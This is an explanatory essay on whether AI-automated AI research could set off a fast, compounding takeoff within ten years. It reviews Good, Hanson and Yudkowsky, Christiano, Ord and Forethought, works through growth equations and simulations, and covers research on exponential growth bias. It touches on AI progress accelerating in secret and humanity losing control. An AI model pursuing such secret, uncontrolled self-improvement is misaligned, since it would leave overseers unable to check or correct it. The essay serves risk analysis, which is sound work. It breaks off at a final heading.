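# Does the prospect of a fast, compounding AI takeoff justify concern within ten years?

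## What is a fast takeoff, and why does the next decade matter?

In AI, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast or hard takeoff would last months or less, while a slow one would last years or decades. A fast takeoff is usually considered possible because AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, whether AI does a small share of the work or all of it. If the loop squeezed years of AI progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

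No one has seen an intelligence explosion, and experts disagree about whether one is coming. The case for worrying about one within ten years starts with how companies make AI systems today.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and a training program adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a maths problem or a programming task many times, an automatic check finds the attempts that worked, and the training program makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers also run many experiments, usually on small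 models first, because a mistake in a full-sized run is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Until about the start of 2025, improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Since then, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem.

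AI progress needs three inputs: compute, data and research. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test new ideas. The most valuable product of research is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute.

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the core of this work roughly between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get scarce compute. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for the engineering. The distinction matters because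 if AI wrote all the code but couldn't judge which experiments to run, the pace of progress would still depend on people.

AI can help with the research that produces better AI, and those better models can then help with further research. AI can also help design chips, but factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model exists. For that reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed.

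### From Turing to the warning of 2026

The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester around 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human abilities. I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, described how this could happen. Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine about as intelligent as a small lizard, spending many times as much to reach the level of a human baby, and then spending a little more to reach a "baby Newton". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

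Good's better-known version dates from 1965, and the philosopher Toby Ord quotes its central passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opens the paper, in the text reproduced on the website organism.earth, by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the passage as an alarm.

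Good's argument that improvement could begin is hard to fault, but his case for an explosion is much weaker. He gives no reason why each machine should be much better than its predecessor or why each round should be quick, and successive improvements can shrink. Ord counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if its gains soon fizzle out. Good also got the timing wrong. According to SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks predictions about superhuman AI, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000. That error is a reason to doubt his dates, but it is little evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed.

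In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, the process should either peter out or "go FOOM". A pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. A commenter objected that someone who admits to having no quantitative model cannot rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth is a different problem from predicting exactly where the asteroid will go. His answer assumes that the keyhole is small, which was the point in dispute.

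Hanson's reply was mostly historical. He described a hypothetical firm, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use such tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that growth that draws on dozens of factors usually adds up to a steady exponential, with rare jumps. One could object that Engelbart's tools left all the thinking to people, so the case is better evidence about partial automation than about a loop that runs without them.

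Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast a "fast" takeoff had to be. Hanson took the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before a critical point, and wrote that the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if such an AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. By then they were arguing about warning time, which matters more for planning than whether a takeoff takes a week.

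In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its best-known form. He argued that because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, someone will build slightly worse versions of a powerful AI first, and those will already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be a drastic change, and AI would have large effects sooner than in a fast one. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano, by then the leading gradualist, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

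For most of this history, only a few academics and bloggers made the argument. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. OpenAI's chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Eric Horvitz) and a co-founder of Anthropic (Jack Clark) are also authors (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The paper's main claim is that AI is on track to do most AI R&D within a few years, that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. The authors do not say that it will happen, and they list several frictions that might prevent it. Their views deserve a good deal of weight on what AI can do inside the laboratories, since some of them run the research in question, but many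 of them have no special standing on how governments would cope.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one.

A timeline estimates when AI will be able to do AI research. "Takeoff" describes how fast AI improves after that. A further question is how much, and how soon, the world outside the laboratories changes as a result.

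When a takeoff starts and how fast it goes are separate questions. AI might take over most AI research in 2029 and then improve at about the pace of recent years, because ideas had become harder to find. Or it might take over only in 2035 and be far beyond human researchers six months later. The word "slow" is especially confusing because readers take it to mean "a long time from now". One forum post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

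Definitions of takeoff also have different starting points. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. That period begins well before AI matches human researchers, so the same course of events will look slower by this measure than by one that starts when AI reaches that level. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows.

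Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about that last step. Some found it self-evident that an AI brilliant at AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected a lag, because an AI might need large amounts of data from each new field before it could do much there. In many sciences, even the best experts cannot find an answer by reasoning alone; they have to run an experiment, look at the result and design the next one. Toner and colleagues observe that such a lag could give governments and others time to respond. A fast takeoff in capabilities would therefore not necessarily change hospitals or factories equally fast.

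### The argument in premises

With those questions apart, the case for concern comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will do most AI R&D within ten years.
2. Once they do, the resulting loop will compound quickly, so that years of AI progress take months or less.
3. Progress at that speed will leave governments, companies and the public too little time to respond after it has begun.
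4. Preparation must therefore start beforehand.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Evidence on the first includes how long a task AI can finish, what share of a company's code and research it produces, and which jobs it still does badly. There are also general reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Chan and colleagues mention that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

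The second premise is harder to check because nobody has run a fully automated loop. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from how much progress extra effort has produced in the past, and from whether scarce compute, slow training runs or difficult tasks would hold it back. The growth equations in this literature make the inference precise but don't improve the data behind it.

Engineers have less to say about the third, which depends on how long laws, safety tests and physical defences take compared with how quickly new dangers arrive. Ord adds that if each new model is a much larger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn what goes wrong with moderately powerful systems before it has to deal with very powerful ones.

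Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion because they think early preparation would be useless or cost too much. The argument therefore also needs evidence about lead times, costs, and whether people could wait for a clear signal. The Georgetown workshop gave little reason to think they could. If a model fails at operating a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic sees a limit on its general intelligence, while an optimist about AI progress blames poor software tools and expects the failure to disappear once the tools are fixed. Because each camp can explain away such results, Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. They also raise the possibility that the acceleration would happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until late.

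Concern requires only a serious chance that the premises are true, even though they are worded with "will". Someone can therefore be concerned without thinking a fast takeoff probable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives the first premise a 60% chance, the second a 25% chance if the first is true, and the third an 80% chance if both are. They would then put the chance of a fast takeoff from AI-run research at 15%, and the chance of one that leaves too little time to respond at 12%. Most people would want some preparation for a 12% chance of something that could make humanity lose control of its own affairs.

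Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely, but agreed in 2008 that someone should be working on it even if the chances were rather small. He objected that if too many people overestimate one scenario, other important ones lose the attention they need. The workshop participants also disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and warranted preparatory action. People who accept an invitation to such a workshop probably take the subject more seriously than most, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It does show that people can disagree a great deal about the odds and still want some of the same things done.

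"Within ten years" means by the end of 2036. The deadline makes the claim testable, since a prediction of a fast takeoff at some unspecified date would be almost impossible to refute, and Good's missed forecast shows how easily dates in this field slip. Ten years is also a short time for a legislature or an international negotiation, so preparation for a takeoff in the early 2030s would have to begin well before anyone could be sure of it. If people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2036, the first premise will have been false and the case for concern within the decade will have failed, though a fast takeoff could still come later.

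## How could AI that builds better AI make progress compound?

Most of the recent attempts to fill the gap in Good's argument for an explosion use an equation from the economics of growth. The equation shows what someone has to believe to expect a fast takeoff, though it can't prove that one will happen.

### Growth at a constant percentage

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. The simplest way for A to grow is by a constant percentage:

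dA/dt = g × A

Here dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and g is the growth rate. If g is constant, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same amount of time. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or roughly sixfold each year. With continuous compounding, that corresponds to a g of about 1.8 (e^1.8 is about 6).

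Sixfold annual growth is already very fast, and five years of it would multiply efficiency by nearly 8,000. But the fifth year would bring the same proportional gain as the first. An intelligence explosion requires the growth rate, g, to rise, either in one large jump or repeatedly. If the rate keeps rising, growth is superexponential.

### Jones's research equation

What sets g? Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a country with more researchers should grow at a faster percentage rate. The economist Charles Jones thought the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model, whose central equation is:

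dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the stock of ideas or the level of technology, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them work on the same idea or have to wait for one another.

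The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into the growth rate:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve by about a quarter. The easy improvements have already been made, so the next 10% improvement takes more work than the last.

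Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. According to Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end a doubling took 18 times as much research as it had in the early 1970s. Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for chips and, assuming that λ is 1, about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so ideas have become harder to find far more quickly in some areas than in others.

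The percentage gains made by a research team of fixed size will therefore keep slowing. To keep g constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, and in Jones's model population growth supplies the extra researchers. While g is constant, A doubles r = λ/β times each time research effort doubles, where r is the returns to research effort. For chips, r is about 5, using Jones's figures and setting λ to 1.

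### When the researchers are software

People take decades to raise and educate, so better AI cannot quickly produce more human researchers. It can produce more AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the compute that runs it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

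g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, C stays fixed, so only A changes on the right-hand side. A rise in A now enlarges the workforce, which raises g through λ, but it also uses up the easy ideas, which lowers g through β. If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop.

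Notation varies in the literature. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. His r and the ratio λ/β cross the threshold at the same point, since both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a simple example to show when progress would compound. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the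 number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

Ideas get harder to find in both stories. The workforce exactly doubles each time, so progress slows down if the number of papers needed more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles. Taken literally, the accelerating story reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, since the steps take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, which adds up to 8.

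### A worked example

The equation for g also shows how long an acceleration would take. Since g is proportional to A^(λ−β), the percentage growth of g is λ−β times the percentage growth of A, which is g itself. So g changes at the rate (λ−β) × g², and the solution is:

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ−β) × t

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the time in years. If λ exceeds β, the left-hand side falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, at which point g would be infinite.

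This example assumes that compute stays fixed and that g₀ is 1.8, which corresponds to the sixfold yearly gain. With illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, 1/g starts at about 0.56 and falls by 0.2 a year, so the pace is ten times faster after about 2.5 years. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5 instead, 1/g rises by 0.1 a year and the pace halves in about 5.6 years. With the same β, the pace of a human workforce that never grew would halve in just over a year.

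The cumulative gains look like this:

| Time since the start | Accelerating (r = 1.5) | Steady (r = 1) | Slowing (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9-fold | 6-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 years | 580-fold | 37-fold | 22-fold |
| 2.5 years | 100,000-fold | 90-fold | 41-fold |

After one year, an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell the three cases apart. A 580-fold gain and a 100,000-fold gain are six months apart.

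The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. This makes r about 1.4, which is lower than the 1.5 in the table. But the gap is almost twice as wide, so the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 1.5 years instead of 2.5. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. Researchers disagree about whether the true value of r is above 1.

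In the example so far, the loop starts at today's pace. It would probably start faster, because full automation would add a great deal of research labour at once. If the pace immediately jumps by some factor, g₀ rises by that factor and every time in the example is divided by it. With an eightfold jump, the accelerating case speeds up a further tenfold in under four months, and the slowing case halves its pace in about eight months.

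But in the slowing case, progress would be falling from eight times today's pace to four times. Over the first year, efficiency would still rise about 7,500-fold, which is nearly five years of software progress at the sixfold rate. Arguing only about whether r is above 1 therefore misses much of what matters, because a large enough initial jump could compress years of progress into months even if the loop slows from the first day.

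That result depends on the slowdown being gentle. In another example, Forethought assumes that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, that r is 0.7, and that no effort is duplicated. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, then much more slowly in later years. The 30-fold gain is perhaps similar to the overall yearly gain in leading AI systems when Forethought wrote in early 2025. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

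### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he argues that ignoring it leads to a mistake about what kinds of growth are possible.

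He compares the loop to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. A continuous equation is good enough for steps that short, but in AI a step could last months or years.

If A rises by A squared in each round, starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With six-month rounds, this growth takes two years and is superexponential, but A is finite at every date. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after three months, before the first round has finished. When rounds have a fixed length, no rule for how much A improves per round can make it infinite by a given date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then.

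Growth towards infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, therefore needs rounds that keep getting shorter. In the best-known example, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve in two years. The scientists could then buy more computing power and speed up improvement again.

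In Solomonoff's equations, the workforce becomes infinite at a date that depends on spending. This takes 4.6 years if a year's budget would buy, at the initial prices, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and instead predicted that a research community 100 times as large was very likely within the 11 years.

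In Ord's simplified version, doubling the speed of computers also doubles the speed of the digital researchers who improve them. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The example still works when growth happens in rounds rather than continuously, because the length of each round shrinks towards zero.

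Ord proves that growth in rounds can be singular only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for an endless series of them to fit into a finite time, and the improvements eventually add up to more than any fixed level. Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

If successive rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds have finished, however fast A grows in each one. If they last a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, they all fit into less than 20 months. A would then grow without limit in that time even if its gains shrank from 1 to a half to a third and so on, because the sum of those gains is infinite.

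Generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, is different from doubling time, which is what most people measure. As Ord points out, a loop that doubles efficiency every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If the improvement per round keeps growing while each round still takes six months, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, and an observer could easily but wrongly conclude that growth will become infinite within a finite time. Likewise, a measure of AI that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next would be growing superexponentially. After a year of that pattern it would be about 310 times as high, but it would not become infinite within any finite time.

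Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise long tasks, in seconds. But a fixed model that keeps doing this would probably run out of useful changes quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times a good deal, but each will probably still have some minimum.

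### From acceleration to plateau

If rounds cannot become arbitrarily short, and each round improves A by a similar percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. Before the explosion, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than it was under human researchers. Eventually A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

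A hypothetical example shows how much efficiency could grow before the plateau. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, the first takes 4.5 months, and each is 10% shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into 45 months, and efficiency would become infinite. If a round can never take less than about a month, the acceleration stops after 14 rounds, or just under three years. From then on, efficiency doubles about every month, or grows roughly 4,000-fold a year. After 45 months, it would be about 17 million times its starting level.

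Ord's correction matters less for the question of danger than it first seems. Hardly anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress, and Ord himself points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, society would get a decade of progress every year. The correction is more useful for forecasting. It suggests that acceleration is temporary and ends when the slowest necessary step cannot go any faster, so the length of that step deserves at least as much attention as the size of each improvement.

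It also limits what anyone could learn from measuring progress, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, and a measurement covers only part of it. An r above 1 over the past year is some evidence of an explosion, but ideas could become harder to find next year, or the rounds could stop getting shorter. Nor would a year of slowing progress rule out an explosion.

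Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion might stop before it produced the best possible reasoner, which is where people often imagine it would end. The best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other design could do with the same chips, and the available training data may lack the information an AI needs to learn certain skills. Two explosions that started from different systems might also stop at different levels of ability.

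### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast progress would be with realistic numbers. Its scenario starts on the day a company uses AI to replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. In this scenario, compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses to check safety or understand what is going on. The speed of progress then depends mostly on three numbers.

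The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves on that first day than it did from 2020 to 2024. Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This is far less than 900 because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work and must share compute for experiments. A simple version of the research equation gives about 15. A survey of five AI researchers implies about 10 when they estimate the total directly, and 28 when they estimate each source of speed-up separately. Forethought's median is lower than these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

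Forethought estimates that r, the returns to research effort, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Its version of r also allows for compute, so it is the ratio λ/β multiplied by the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments. Forethought reached the median by making many upward and downward adjustments to one estimate from image recognition.

The last number is the distance to the ceiling. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, whereas a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so AI would have to become roughly 10,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as a person. Human learning is probably far from optimal too, since people live only a few decades and spend most of that time on things unrelated to their profession. Combining such factors, Forethought estimates that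 the ceiling is between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. It takes the recent pace to be a tenfold gain per year from software and compute combined, which makes that distance equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

The simulation then moves forward one software doubling at a time. After each doubling it adjusts the length of the next one according to r, and it lowers r by a fixed amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. A further number controls how strongly extra labour affects the pace. Forethought repeats this many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, which gives these results:

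| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and warns readers to trust at most one digit. It assumes that software and compute have each supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Three years is about how long it took to get from OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT.

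With every number at its median, most of the speed-up comes from the eightfold jump on the first day. After that, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The one-year probabilities also depend mostly on the initial jump. Forethought treats each doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance of starting at least six times faster and a 17% chance of starting at least 20 times faster. Those speeds would deliver three and ten years of overall progress in a year if the pace then stayed constant, and their probabilities are almost identical to the simulation's results. Over a year, acceleration in some runs and slowing in others seem to roughly cancel out. Doubts about the initial jump therefore apply to the 60% estimate as well.

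By contrast, every run counted in the four-month column must have accelerated a great deal after its initial jump in speed. Fitting ten years of overall progress into four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before, well above the largest initial jump that Forethought allows.

Forethought also tried two variations. In one, AI gradually speeds up research during the years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because this version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. In the other, developers must train each new generation from scratch, and the results barely change. But that version lets training runs shorten without limit as progress speeds up, which Ord thinks is unlikely. An earlier, rougher note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025),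 found that retraining made the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasted 100 days.

All the probabilities are conditional on full automation, so none of them is a forecast for a particular year. They also depend on the input ranges, and Forethought describes the distance to the ceiling as largely guesswork. Even so, a period of progress three to ten times as fast as before requires much less extreme assumptions than one in which AI leaps ahead in days.

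### More efficient or more intelligent?

In these equations, A is the efficiency of software, and L = C × A is the labour a given stock of chips can supply. None of them describes an explosion of intelligence, and Ord says that "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more effective.

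Modelling intelligence directly is hard because there is no agreed scale for it. Chess programs' ratings, for example, have risen roughly linearly over time. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both measures are reasonable, so a claim that AI is improving superexponentially means little without a stated measure.

Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes at a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite when it stops making any. Its reliability at that kind of task has then reached 100%, but it might still be poor at everything else.

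Forethought tries to include capability in its simulation by converting it into efficiency. If a better model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old one would, Forethought counts that as one doubling of efficiency. The conversion relies on toy experiments and studies of how much people's productivity varies with their ability, and Forethought admits that it is speculative. It also assumes that a given proportional gain in efficiency will keep producing as much capability as it did in the past. That assumption could fail for tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly and reliably, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose solutions a computer can score.

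Chan and colleagues also question simply counting researchers, because even an enormous number of mediocre ones may be no substitute for one genius. If so, these models overstate what a company would gain from running more copies of the same AI and understate what it would gain from a better one.

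## Why do people misjudge compounding growth?

A quantity that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line will expect only 22-fold growth after three years, about 4% of the correct figure. Chan and colleagues estimate a similar doubling time for AI training efficiency, about 4.5 months.

People tend to underestimate how large a compounding quantity becomes, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. It is one reason a fast takeoff sounds absurd to many people. The opposite mistake, assuming that growth will continue when it is about to level off, can make a takeoff sound inevitable.

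### Experiments since 1975

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people figures for a few successive years and asked them to guess a later value by intuition. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in one such experiment guessed less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

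A typical series from this research runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later is about 22,000. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe people's guesses with a simple formula. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were:

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general tendency to name large numbers. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by about 1.22 each year and ends up at roughly 400. So people do compound, but at a much lower rate than the figures they see imply.

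Seeing more data points can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. For a series that rose from 3 to 148, the curves fitted to the students' answers give about 800 for those who saw three points and about 300 for those who saw seven. The correct answer was about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the points move closer together. If so, frequent small AI releases might make progress look slower than one large release a year would, even if the total gain were the same.

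The bias also costs people money. Suppose someone repays a $1,000 loan in 12 monthly instalments of $100. The interest rate looks like 20%, but it is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used American surveys that had asked households about such a loan. Nearly everyone underestimated the interest rate, and the more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for many other differences between households. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants in one experiment expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line.

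People could protect themselves by using a calculator or asking for help, but only if they knew they needed to. Even then, a calculator can't help someone who has set up the wrong sum. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff found that participants were overconfident both about their answers to compounding questions and about their ability to solve them with a spreadsheet. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer paid people for accuracy and likewise found that they strongly overestimated how accurate they were.

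### The pandemic as a test

In early 2020, millions of people had a practical reason to understand exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The question was about days that had already passed, so participants could not justify underestimating the growth by saying that the epidemic might slow down.

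Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave the same kind of problem to two groups, one with growth rates and the other with the equivalent doubling times. The correct answers are for 974 initial cases and 30 days of growth.

| What participants read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
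| Cases grow 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Growth falls from 26% to 9% a day: cases avoided | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days: cases avoided | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

The last two rows show that people also underestimate how much a slowdown achieves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that this mistake did not simply follow from the first. Among participants who answered the question about slowing first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times estimated a benefit smaller than the difference between their own two growth estimates.

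The same arithmetic applies to any attempt to slow AI down. If the doubling time in the opening example rose from four months to eight, total growth over three years would be 23-fold instead of 512-fold. Someone who underestimates compounding will therefore tend to underrate both the danger of rapid progress and the value of slowing it.

### What helps, and do experts do better?

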